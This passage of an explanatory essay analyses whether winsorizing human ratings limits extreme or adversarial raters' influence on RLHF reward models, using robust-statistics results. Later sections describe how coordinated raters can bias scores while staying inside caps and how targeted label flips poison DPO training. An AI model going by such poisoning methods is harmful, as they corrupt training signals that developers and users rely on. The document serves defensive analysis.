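# Does winsorizing human feedback limit the influence of extreme or adversarial raters on a reward model?

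## How ratings become a reward model, and what winsorizing changes

Winsorizing keeps a few extreme values from dominating an average by replacing the largest and smallest values in a set with less extreme ones before averaging. Survey researchers and compilers of stock indexes use it. It could also be used in training AI language models, where developers pay people to judge a model's responses. A few of those people may give wild scores, and a few may deliberately try to push the model in a direction of their own. Winsorizing would be very easy to apply, but how well it would protect against these raters depends on how developers turn human judgments into a training signal.

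### From ratings to a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect judgments of responses from people, called raters, and use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how good a response is. Then they adjust the language model by trial and reward so that its responses earn higher predictions. Raters influence the language model only through the reward model, so any distortion they introduce also passes through it.

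OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is an early and much-copied example. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Although these raters had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Some disagreement is normal in this kind of data, even when no rater behaves badly.

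Feedback comes in two main forms. A rater can give a single response a score, or can make a comparison by choosing the better of two responses. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used scores. About 1,000 raters marked responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, with at least three raters per response. The reward model was a large language model with an extra final layer that outputs numbers, and the researchers trained it to make those numbers match the human scores. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, was the mean squared error:

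$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-s_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is a response to it, and $s_i$ is the response's score, either one rater's or an average of several. The model predicts this score as $r_\theta(x_i,y_i)$, where $\theta$ are the internal settings that training adjusts.

Suppose several raters score the same response and the model is free to predict any number $r$ for it. The squared error is smallest when $r$ is the arithmetic mean of the scores $s_i$, because that is where its slope, $2\sum_i (r-s_i)$, equals zero. A reward model trained this way is therefore sensitive to extreme scores, just as the mean is. (Absolute error would lead to the median instead.) A real reward model also generalizes from one response to similar ones, so a distorted score can shift predictions for responses that the rater never saw.

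Most developers use comparisons instead. To turn them into a reward model they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that assigns each item a hidden strength. If response 1 has strength $p_1$ and response 2 has strength $p_2$, the chance that a rater prefers response 1 is $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives the form used in RLHF:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

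The predicted chance that a rater chooses one response over another depends only on the difference in their rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss for a single comparison is $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the reward of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. If the model already scores the chosen response 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the rewards more strongly to correct the order.

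*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this formula and notes that they often fail in practice. One is that comparisons are independent of each other and don't depend on who made them. The loss has no term for the rater, so a comparison from someone who clicked at random counts as much as one from someone who spent ten minutes on it.

Many raters who compare two responses also mark how strongly they prefer one, for example on a scale from −4 to 4. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes how several well-known projects reduce these marks to two or three categories, then train the reward model as though they had averaged the categories. If seven raters out of ten prefer the first response, training pulls the model's predicted probability that it is preferred toward 0.7. A mark of 4 has the same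 effect as a mark of 1, so there are no extreme values left to cap. Meta's Llama 2 was a partial exception. Lambert recounts that its developers used the strength of each preference as a margin in the loss, then dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the gains had faded.

The two routes are related. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering the squared error on scores also lowers an upper bound on how often the reward model puts a pair in the wrong order. Accurate scores therefore help the model rank pairs correctly, and scores distorted by a few raters can make its rankings less accurate.

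In the last step the reward model steers the language model. The core of the objective in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is to maximize the average of

$$r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_0$ is the version it started from. The first term rewards responses that the reward model rates highly. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty limits how far a faulty reward can carry the language model, whatever caused the fault. It does nothing to repair the reward itself.

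### Winsorizing, trimming and the median

The textbook procedure works by counting. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest, $y_{(1)}$ to $y_{(n)}$, and choose a number $k$. Replace the $k$ lowest scores with the next lowest, and the $k$ highest with the next highest. The average of the result is the winsorized mean, as SAS's *Trimmed and Winsorized Means*, a page from the statistics-software company, defines it. Write $a$ for the lowest score that keeps its value, $y_{(k+1)}$, and $b$ for the highest, $y_{(n-k)}$. Any score below $a$ then counts as $a$, and any score above $b$ counts as $b$:

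$$\bar y_{w}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min\bigl(b,\ \max(a,\ y_j)\bigr)$$

Trimming discards the same $2k$ scores and averages the remaining $n-2k$. The median, which is the middle score or the midpoint of the middle two, is the result of trimming as many scores as possible. Winsorizing falls between these methods and the plain mean because it keeps every rater in the average but treats an extreme score as a moderately extreme one.

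In practice, people often set the limits, or caps, at percentiles, raising scores below the 5th percentile to that value and lowering scores above the 95th to that one. Others fix the caps in advance, say at 0 and 10. According to SAS (2017), the percentile version is not strictly winsorizing, because repeated values can make it alter more scores at one end than at the other. Repeated values are unavoidable in ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, if more than 5% of raters give a 0 and more than 5% give a 4, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0 and 4, so the caps change nothing.

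Suppose ten raters score one response on an open scale and give 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 100. The table shows each method's result for these scores and for two variations. In one, the scale stops at 10, so the last rater can give at most 10. In the other, one of the raters who gave 7 gives 100 instead.

| Method | One score of 100 | Last score limited to 10 | Two scores of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
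| Mean | 15.1 | 6.1 | 24.4 |
| Mean after a fixed cap at 10 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Winsorized mean, *k* = 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 24.5 |
| Trimmed mean, *k* = 1 | 5.875 | 5.875 | 17.5 |
| Median | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Winsorizing works as intended against a single score of 100. The ordinary mean of 15.1 is higher than nine of the ten scores, while the winsorized mean of 5.9 summarizes those nine fairly. The tenth rater still has some influence, since the other nine scores average 5.67 and winsorizing changed the 100 to a 7 instead of removing it.

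Most of this benefit disappears when the scale has a maximum. If the maximum is 10, the plain mean is only 6.1, and winsorizing lowers it by 0.2. As the tenth rater's score varies from 0 to 10, the plain mean ranges from 5.1 to 6.1 and the winsorized mean from 5.5 to 5.9. Winsorizing therefore reduces the rater's influence from a range of 1 point to 0.4, but the bounded scale had already prevented much larger shifts in the mean.

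Winsorizing fails in the last column, where two scores are 100. It replaces the highest score with its neighbour, which is also 100. The only score that changes is the lowest, which rises from 4 to 5, so the winsorized mean is slightly worse than the ordinary mean. Setting $k$ to 2 would bring it back to 5.9, but a developer would have to know in advance how many bad scores to expect, a condition that statisticians have worked out in general. The fixed cap does better here, at 6.4, because no rater can influence where it is set.

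### Where in the process a cap can go

The example caps the raw scores for one response before averaging them. A developer could also compute one pair of caps for the whole dataset, but a result from outside AI suggests that this can fail when outliers cluster. *SHIFT* (2026) compares methods for fitting dose-response curves to contaminated data. One method caps every outcome at three times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect. The cap detected outliers nearly perfectly, but the fitted curve was still distorted wherever they clustered, because the capped values all pulled it in the same direction. Raters who give extreme scores on only one topic would produce the same kind of cluster.

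A cap can also apply to a summary of each rater, such as how far that person's scores are, on average, above or below everyone else's. This would catch someone who shifts every score slightly without giving an extreme one. The nearest evidence comes from a different problem. *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (2025) combines estimates from many related datasets, some of them corrupted, and tests the effect of winsorizing the estimate from each source. In a simulation with modest outliers, winsorizing clipped every honest estimate and lost real signal once more than half of the sources were corrupt. The simulation also used the true share of corrupt sources to set the cap. Someone who has only a cautious upper bound on that share, as is usual, would clip the estimates more.

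Capping raw scores and capping rater summaries both happen before aggregation. A developer can instead cap each data point's pull on the model in the training loss, where aggregation takes place. Under squared error, this pull is proportional to the distance between the score and the prediction. If the model predicts 6, a score of 7 has a pull of 2 and a score of 100 has a pull of 188. The Huber loss, a common substitute, is squared for small errors and linear beyond a chosen distance, so the pull stops growing at that point. Whether a score counts as extreme then depends on the response. A cap on raw scores would leave a 0 unchanged on most scales, because 0 is an ordinary score, but a cap in the loss would limit the pull of a 0 given to a response with a predicted score of 9.

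Developers already limit how much a single prompt can contribute to the loss, for reasons unrelated to extreme raters. A prompt with nine ranked responses yields 36 comparisons and a prompt with four yields only 6, so InstructGPT's developers divided each prompt's loss by its number of comparisons. Lambert explains that this keeps prompts with many responses from dominating. Dividing each rater's loss by their number of comparisons would similarly limit the influence of one prolific rater, but it would not change the ratings themselves.

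The last place to winsorize is the reward model's output, after the ratings have been aggregated. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) covers normalizing and clipping rewards before they reach the language model, and recommends a loose limit because the best one is hard to find in a few trials. *LongR* (2026) tested a floor of −1 on a reward computed without human raters, which raised the average result on a test of long-document reasoning from 36.23 to 36.98. Gains like this come from limiting extreme rewards during training and have little to do with who shaped the reward model. If a group of raters has taught the model to prefer response A to response B, clipping preserves that order, or produces a tie if both rewards lie beyond the same limit.

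Output caps have another problem when the reward model learned from comparisons. Wang and colleagues point out that shifting every reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. The zero point can therefore differ from prompt to prompt, so a fixed cap may change rewards a lot on one prompt and not at all on another, for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Four kinds of outlying rater

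No one can tell from a rating of 100 alone why the rater gave it. The rater may have carelessly typed an extra zero. Careless raters rush, misread the instructions or click at random. Their errors have little to do with the responses, so many of them cancel out over a large dataset. A cap helps with the few errors that are too large to cancel out.

Other raters give unusual ratings because they sincerely see things differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference data as judgments made in a cultural context and under time pressure, about which two reasonable people may disagree. Sincere but unusual ratings can also be informative. Kagrecha and colleagues give the example of a habitually harsh rater. Someone who knows the habit can use exactly how low the score is to predict what other people will say, and a cap would erase that detail. The statistician John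 Tukey objected more broadly in 1960 that observations stripped of their tails are no longer a sample, a remark SAS quotes with approval. One alternative to pooling raters is to model each one separately. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to each user, which avoids averaging preferences across people but requires enough comparisons from every person.

A lone manipulator chooses scores to serve a goal. This rater gains nothing by exceeding a known cap, so they will score right at the cap on as many responses as the job allows. In the ten-rater example, winsorizing limits their influence well on any single response.

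A coordinated group is much harder to contain, because its members can supply the scores that the procedure uses as replacements. In Peter Huber's older statistical model, a fixed fraction of the data comes from some unknown distribution, which is a reasonable picture of careless raters. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) uses a harsher model, in which an adversary sees the clean data before choosing which points to replace. Raters who can see or guess one another's scores come close to that. They also need not look extreme. If the last three raters in the example agree to give 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, the ten scores are the same as if those three had honestly loved the response. The plain mean is then 6.7, and the winsorized mean, with one score replaced at each end, is 6.8.

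## What statistics proves about capped averages

Three coordinated raters out of ten are a large share. Winsorizing is more likely to work when a hundred people score the same response, only a few of them are corrupt, and the developer wants the mean of the honest scores. Statisticians have studied this case closely, and their results show how much a cap can help under favorable conditions.

### Breakdown point and influence function

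One measure of robustness counts the bad scores that an estimate can absorb. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push the estimate as far away as they like. Zuo (2021), in *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean*, writes the definition as

$$\min_{1\le m\le n}\Bigl\{\frac{m}{n}:\ \sup\,\bigl|T(\text{scores with } m \text{ replaced})-T(\text{original scores})\bigr|=\infty\Bigr\}$$

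where $T$ is the estimate and the supremum covers every way of replacing $m$ of the $n$ scores. The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, because a single rater on an open scale can drag it anywhere. The median's is about one half, and no estimate that shifts along with the data can do better. A mean that winsorizes or trims $k$ scores at each end survives $k$ bad scores and fails at $k+1$, which is why replacing one score at each end coped with a single 100 and failed against two. In large samples the breakdown point is simply the fraction that the method caps or discards at each end, as *The Trimmed Mean in Non-parametric Regression Function Estimation* (2019) proves for a trimmed mean used to fit curves.

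The influence function measures the effect of a very small amount of bad data on an estimate. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022), following a standard textbook, defines it as the change in the estimate when a tiny share $t$ of scores with value $x$ is mixed into the honest distribution $F$, divided by $t$.

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{t\to 0}\frac{T\bigl((1-t)F+t\,\delta_x\bigr)-T(F)}{t}$$

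Here $\delta_x$ is a distribution in which every score equals $x$. If the influence at some score is 3, giving that score a 1% share of the data moves the estimate by about 0.03. The table assumes 100 raters, honest scores that follow a bell curve, and ten scores winsorized or trimmed at each end. Influence is in standard deviations of the honest scores.

| Estimate | Breakdown point | Influence of a score 1 SD above the mean | 3 SD above | 10 SD above |
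|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Winsorized mean | 11% | 1 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Median | 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

All the estimates except the mean have bounded influence, so a single score can shift them only by a limited amount. None of these bounded estimates is redescending, which would mean that a score's influence falls back toward zero as the score becomes more extreme. An absurdly high score therefore has as much influence as a merely high one.

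The winsorized mean has an odd feature that the table hides. Its influence rises smoothly to 1.28 at the upper cap, which lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, then jumps to 1.85. Chao, Hu and Huang (2026), in *Separate versus Pooled Winsorization in Difference-in-Differences*, give the general formula. For a symmetric distribution centred on zero, with a fraction $\varepsilon$ capped at each end, it reduces to

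$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{between the caps}\\[2pt] b+\varepsilon/f(b) & \text{above the upper cap } b\end{cases}$$

and the mirror image below the lower cap, where $f(b)$ is the density of honest scores at the cap. The extra term arises because the caps are themselves percentiles of the data. One more score beyond the upper cap nudges both caps upward, and every score sitting at a cap moves with them. The jump is largest where honest scores are sparse, since a percentile moves furthest there.

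The influence function has no such jump when the caps are fixed in advance. *Truncated, Censored, and Actuarial Payment-type Moments for Robust Fitting* (2021) shows that it is then a constant multiple of the trimmed mean's influence function. With fixed caps in the same places as above, the multiple is 0.8 and the largest possible influence is 1.28.

Winsorizing can make an average less precise when every rater is honest. In large samples, an estimate's variance can be calculated from the average squared influence of the scores. For scores that follow a bell curve, winsorizing 10% at each end raises the variance by about 4% compared with the plain average, trimming the same share raises it by about 6%, and using the median raises it by about 57%. When honest scores have heavy tails (very distant values are fairly common), winsorizing can lower the variance instead.

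Neither measure is enough for ratings, because a developer also needs to know how large the error can be at a given share of contaminated ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, nobody can push an average arbitrarily far, so breakdown in the formal sense never happens. The influence function describes the effect of a vanishingly small share of contamination, but attackers might make up 5% or 10% of the raters.

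### A guarantee against an adversary

*Winsorized mean estimation with heavy tails and adversarial contamination* (Kock and Preinerstorfer, 2025) proves a limit on this error for the ordinary winsorized mean. In its model, $n$ honest scores are independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$. As in the harsher model described earlier, an adversary sees these scores and then chooses up to a share $\eta$ of them to replace. The developer tries to estimate $\mu$ from the altered list alone.

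This adversary is stronger than a group of people who sign up as raters and misreport. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, point out that the attacker also chooses which honest scores to remove. For example, someone who broke into the accounts of the five harshest raters could remove those raters' scores. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves that any estimator that uses no internal randomness and is robust to the strong adversary is also reliable on honest data with heavy tails.

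The developer must decide what fraction $\varepsilon$ of the scores to cap at each end. It has to be at least $\eta$, or the attackers could all report huge scores and set the upper cap themselves. Kock and Preinerstorfer use

$$\varepsilon=\lambda_1\,\eta+\lambda_2\,\frac{\log(6/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the developer accepts. The first term covers the attackers, and $\lambda_1$ can be any number above 1. The second is a margin for bad luck, since the percentiles of a limited sample wander around the true ones. The formula for $\lambda_2$ is long, but it follows from $\lambda_1$, $n$ and $\delta$. As long as $\varepsilon$ stays below one half, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

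$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\ \le\ A\,\sigma_m\,\eta^{\,1-1/m}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log(6/\delta)}{n}}+B\,\sigma_m\Bigl(\frac{\log(6/\delta)}{n}\Bigr)^{1-1/m}$$

The first term is the damage that the attackers can do, and it does not depend on $n$. The last two terms are ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more people rate the response. $A$ and $B$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the honest scores. $\sigma_m$ is a related measure of spread, defined as the $m$-th root of the average of $|X-\mu|^m$, and it equals $\sigma$ when $m=2$. A distribution has $m$ moments when this average is finite, and distributions with more moments have thinner tails.

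If the developer knows only that the variance is finite, then $m=2$ and the damage is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$. With 5% of the raters corrupt, $\sqrt{\eta}$ is 0.22. With four finite moments the factor is $\eta^{3/4}$, or 0.11, and as $m$ grows it approaches $\eta$ itself, 0.05. Thin tails help because an attacker's score has to stay close to the honest ones to avoid the cap. However, $\sigma_m$ also grows with $m$, which partly offsets the gain. No estimator can improve on the order of this first term, because an attack can look exactly like a rare honest opinion.

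### What the guarantee requires with 100 raters

Take 100 raters, 5 of them corrupt, and 99% confidence. Kock and Preinerstorfer give $\lambda_1=1.1$ and $\lambda_2=3.14$ as suitable values for this sample size and confidence level. The formula then gives

$$\varepsilon=1.1\times 0.05+3.14\times\frac{\log 600}{100}\approx 0.055+0.201=0.256$$

The caps are therefore the 26th lowest and 26th highest scores, and half of the ratings lie beyond them. Only about a fifth of this capping is due to the attackers. The rest is the margin for luck, which shrinks as raters are added. With 1,000 raters and 50 attackers, $\varepsilon$ falls to about 11%. With fewer than 25 raters, $\varepsilon$ would exceed one half and the guarantee would no longer apply.

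Capping half the data loses little precision if honest scores follow a bell curve. The variance of the average rises by about 14%, as it would if 13 of the 100 raters were removed.

The limit on the error is much less useful. With $\lambda_1=1.1$ and $m=2$, the constant $A$ is about 92, so the first term alone allows an error of 20 standard deviations, which excludes no possible error on a scale from 0 to 10. Raising $\lambda_1$ to about 3.1 lowers $A$ to 18, but it caps 38% of scores at each end and still allows an error of 4 standard deviations. Kock and Preinerstorfer describe such constants as "likely overly conservative". The theorem shows how the damage grows with the contamination share and helps in choosing how much to cap, but it doesn't give a realistic figure for the damage.

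It does improve considerably on its predecessor, *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019), which used half of the scores to set the caps and averaged only the other half. Lugosi and Mendelson called the result a trimmed mean, although it caps scores and discards none. Their rule is $\varepsilon=8\eta+12\log(4/\delta)/N$, where $N$ is half the number of raters. Since $\varepsilon$ must stay below one half, $\eta$ must be below 6.25%. In the example with 100 raters, the rule gives $\varepsilon=1.84$, which is impossible because a fraction can't exceed one. At 5% contamination and 99% confidence, the rule would require more than 1,400 raters for one response.

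Both rules need a value for $\eta$, which a developer rarely knows. An upper bound is enough, as Lugosi and Mendelson note, but the error guarantee is then the one for that bound. Kock and Preinerstorfer offer an alternative based on Lepski's method, a general technique for choosing a setting without knowing the ideal one. The developer lists candidate values of $\eta$ from high to low and computes a winsorized mean for each, together with an interval that should contain $\mu$ if the true $\eta$ is no larger than the candidate. The intervals for all such candidates should therefore overlap. The developer works down the list as long as all the intervals so far have a point in common, then takes the midpoint of the part they share. The damage term has the same order as if $\eta$ were known, but its constant is at least twice as large.

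This method would not work well with 100 raters. If each candidate is half the one before, the list contains only 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. The intervals use the same conservative constants, and computing them also requires the developer to know the spread of the honest scores. With a typical spread on a scale from 0 to 10, every interval is wider than the whole scale, so the intervals always overlap and the method ends at 6.25% whatever the attackers do. The method can expose a gross failure on a scale with no upper or lower limit, where a broken estimate lands far from the others.

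### Attacking from inside the cap

The proof of the theorem splits the error into three parts: the effect of the corrupt scores, ordinary sampling noise, and the change that capping makes to the honest mean. If the caps are fixed, the corrupt scores can shift the average by at most $\eta$ times the distance between the caps. An attacker can cause much of that shift without giving an extreme score.

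Suppose 100 honest raters would give a response five 3s, ten 4s, twenty 5s, thirty 6s, twenty 7s, ten 8s and five 9s, for a mean of 6. Now suppose attackers replace five or ten of the raters who would have given a 6. Each attacker reports 10 if that is the scale's maximum, or an arbitrarily chosen 1,000 if the scale has no maximum.

| Method | 5 attackers, scale to 10 | 5 attackers, open scale | 10 attackers, scale to 10 | 10 attackers, open scale |
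|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.20 | 55.70 | 6.40 | 105.40 |
| Winsorized mean, *k* = 10 | 6.10 | 6.10 | 6.35 | 6.35 |
| Winsorized mean, *k* = 25 | 6.05 | 6.05 | 6.10 | 6.10 |
| Trimmed mean, *k* = 11 | 6.13 | 6.13 | 6.31 | 6.31 |
| Median | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On the open scale, winsorizing makes an otherwise unusable average usable. On the bounded scale, the theorem's recommended heavy cap cuts the attackers' effect to a quarter of its original size, leaving 0.05 points for five attackers and 0.10 for ten.

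With 25 scores replaced at each end, the upper cap is 7, so attackers who report 7 produce the same averages, 6.05 and 6.10, as attackers who report 10 or 1,000. The cap doesn't change their 7s, which are identical to the scores of the twenty honest raters who gave a 7. With the lighter cap, exaggerating can raise the average further. Ten attackers who report 8 move the average to 6.20, while ten who report 9 or more raise the cap from 8 to 9 and the average to 6.35.

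Attackers can raise the average more if they choose which raters to replace. If five attackers replace the five raters who gave a 3, the average under the heavy cap rises to 6.10, an increase of exactly 5% of the distance between the caps at 5 and 7. If ten attackers replace the ten lowest scorers, the average rises to 6.45. Removing that many low scores lifts the lower cap from 5 to 6, and because the scale is coarse, many honest scores move up with it.

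On an open scale, the shift that attackers can still cause depends on how widely the honest raters differ, because the honest scores determine how far apart the caps are. If honest scores follow a bell curve and 25.6% of scores are capped at each end, 5% of raters can shift the winsorized mean by about 0.08 standard deviations, and 10% can shift it by 0.17. If the honest standard deviation is 20 points, these shifts are 1.6 and 3.4 points. In the 5% case, each attacker needs to report a score only 0.78 standard deviations above the honest mean, and about one in five honest raters gives a higher score than that.

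These shifts are small next to the sampling noise for a single response. In the ten-point example, the standard error of the plain mean is 0.14, nearly three times the shift from five attackers. But averaging over many responses reduces the noise without reducing a coordinated push. Attackers who raise every response that takes their side and lower every response that opposes it also move the gap between the two by twice the shift in a single response. If the attackers' share $\eta$ stays the same, De Juan and Mazuelas show that the error levels off at a floor set by the attackers after about $\log(2/\delta)/\eta$ raters, up to a constant, where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. At 99% confidence, that is roughly 106 raters for a 5% share and 53 for a 10% share.

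### Skewed scores and shared caps

Capping can shift an average even when there are no attackers. It raises the lowest scores and lowers the highest ones, and the two effects cancel only if the tails balance. With ratings they often don't, since a good response gets many high scores and a few very low ones.

Chao and colleagues illustrate how much capping can change an estimate with data on US investment advisers. After a reform moved mid-sized firms from federal to state oversight, an earlier study compared the change in customer complaints at those firms with the change at firms whose regulator stayed the same. Without capping, the estimated effect was 0.137 complaints per 100 representatives. Capping the top and bottom 1% of the pooled data reduced it to 0.055, and capping each group and period separately reduced it to 0.047. Only the 0.055 estimate was statistically significant at the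 5% level. Capping 2% of the data therefore removed more than half of the estimated effect, though we can't tell from this comparison which estimate is closest to the truth.

Chao and colleagues also prove that shared caps themselves introduce bias. In their example, every group has the same bell-shaped spread and one group has a higher mean. Separate caps preserve the difference between groups, while shared caps always shrink it, because they lower the top scores in the higher group and raise the bottom scores in the others. Similarly, if the honest mean scores of two responses are three standard deviations apart, capping 25.6% of the pooled scores at each end would shrink the gap to about 2.2 standard deviations. The researchers also show that when scores are heavy-tailed but honest, separate caps can achieve the kind of error guarantee described above, but no rule for choosing shared caps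 can. A reward model has to tell better responses from worse ones, so a developer with enough raters should set the caps separately for each response.

### Other robust averages

*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* proves that the trimmed mean's error also has the best possible order under the strong adversary. With 100 raters, 5 of them corrupt, and 99% confidence, the trimmed mean discards 11 scores at each end, while the winsorized mean replaces 25. But in the ten-point example the trimmed mean shifted more, by 0.13 points compared with 0.05, so adjusting the data less isn't always an advantage.

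Median-of-means splits the raters at random into groups of equal size, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages, so a few attackers can corrupt only a few groups. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that this method has the best possible order of error when only the variance is known to be finite, the same $\sqrt{\eta}$ that winsorizing achieves. For thin-tailed scores, which include all scores on a bounded scale, its worst-case damage is of order $\eta^{2/3}$, while the trimmed mean achieves $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$. If attackers make up 5% of raters, these are 0.14 and 0.09, ignoring constants. Median-of-means does better than the trimmed mean when honest scores are symmetric, with damage of order $\eta$, or 0.05.

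It also has practical drawbacks. At 99% confidence, the rule for choosing the number of groups gives at least 530 groups, so the guarantee requires at least 530 raters per response. And since a single extreme score can corrupt a group, attackers do the most damage by spreading across groups. Zuo shows that the breakdown point falls as the groups grow. With 100 raters in groups of five, ten attackers in ten different groups are enough to break the estimate.

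Zuo proposes a version of winsorizing that sets the caps at a chosen multiple of the median absolute deviation above and below the median. Attackers can't move these caps far until they make up half of the raters, so the breakdown point rises to 50%. The developer also doesn't have to choose in advance how many scores to replace. In the ten-point example, the median is 6 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so caps at three deviations would be 3 and 9. These caps would alter no honest score, but they would also limit attackers very little, since five attackers who report 10 would still shift the mean by 0.15. The method fails on a coarse scale if more than half of the raters give the same score, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and both caps equal the median.

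The plain median resisted every attack in the table, but it ignores most differences between responses. A response whose scores average 6.4 can have the same median as one that averages 5.7, so a developer couldn't use the median to rank them. Using the median also changes what the developer is estimating, since the median and mean of skewed scores differ even when every rater is honest.

### The assumption of independent honest scores

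All these guarantees assume that the honest scores are independent draws from one distribution. This is reasonable for the scores of one response if a developer picks raters at random from a large pool and each rater judges alone. The mean $\mu$ is then the average over the whole pool, including harsh and lenient raters. The theorems don't establish that the pool resembles the people who will use the model.

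The independence assumption fails more easily, because raters who discuss their work, follow the same misleading instruction or see one another's scores make correlated errors. A hundred such scores may carry only as much information as twenty independent ones, in which case both the margin for luck and the sampling terms in the theorem are too small. Capping doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share, because the mistake also shifts the percentiles that set the caps.

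The contamination share also has to hold among the people who rate each response. A group that makes up 5% of a workforce can be 30% of the people who rate one topic if raters choose their own tasks or the group concentrates its effort there. A cap designed for 5% would then let the group largely determine the average ratings of those responses.

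## Why capping does little for choices between two responses

The results so far concern averages of scores, but most reward models learn from comparisons. Comparisons have no extreme values to cap, so hostile raters have to do damage by means other than extreme scores.

### A comparison has no extreme value

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses, each choice is recorded as 0 or 1, and a developer winsorizes the five lowest and five highest values. If six or more raters are in the minority, the replacement values equal the values they replace, so nothing changes. If the minority has five or fewer raters, their choices are changed to match the majority's and the result becomes unanimous. This exaggerates the majority's preference, because under the Bradley-Terry model a 95–5 split corresponds to a reward gap of 2.94, while a unanimous result has no finite gap.

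Fixed caps inside the range don't help much either. With caps at 0.1 and 0.9, every 0 counts as 0.1 and every 1 as 0.9, so a response that 70% of raters prefer gets an average of 0.66. If attackers push that share from 70% to 40%, the capped average falls from 0.66 to 0.42. The caps shrink both the attackers' effect and the honest signal by a fifth, and the order of the two responses still reverses.

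Di, He and Gu (2024) make the same point about measuring an attack in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. They study a program that repeatedly picks two options, learns which one a rater prefers, and adjusts its later picks. An adversary sees each pair and the true preference, then decides whether to flip the label. When feedback is numerical, researchers can measure corruption by adding up the sizes of the changes or by counting them. With label flips, the two totals are equal because every flip has size 1.

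An attacker can still choose which pairs to target, which response to favour, and how many labels to flip. If seven of ten raters prefer response A, the fitted reward gap is 0.85 in its favour. Flipping one of those seven labels lowers the gap to 0.41, flipping two produces a tie, and flipping three reverses the order.

### The gradient of one comparison

To see why the choice of pairs matters, take a reward that is linear in some features of the response, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that describe a response to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ holds the weights that training adjusts. For one comparison, let $v$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss is then

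$$\ell(\theta)=-\log\sigma(\theta^\top v)$$

The slope of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=-\bigl(1-\sigma(\theta^\top v)\bigr)\,v$$

Training moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction, toward $v$, by an amount that is the product of two factors. The factor in brackets is the prediction error, which is the probability the model gave to the response the rater didn't choose. It always lies between 0 and 1, however wrong the label looks. For example, the error is 0.12 if the model scored the chosen response 2 points above the other, and 0.88 if it scored it 2 points below. The feature difference $v$ has no such limit. It depends on the two responses, and capping labels doesn't affect it.

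The same formula gives the effect of flipping a label. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the true choice, the correct label contributes a gradient of $-(1-p)v$ and the flipped label contributes $pv$. The flip therefore changes the gradient by $v$, whatever $p$ is, so it has as much effect on an obvious pair as on a close one with the same feature difference.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use this fact to study direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO is a popular alternative to RLHF that skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It treats

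$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward, where $\pi_0$ is again the starting model and $\beta$ a fixed number. The loss is otherwise the Bradley-Terry loss, so results about one method often carry over to the other. When the language model's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a term that cancels within each pair, a flip shifts the DPO gradient by exactly $\beta v$. An attacker who knows the features can therefore compute the effect of every possible flip before training starts, and pick a set whose combined shift points toward a chosen goal.

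### Leverage

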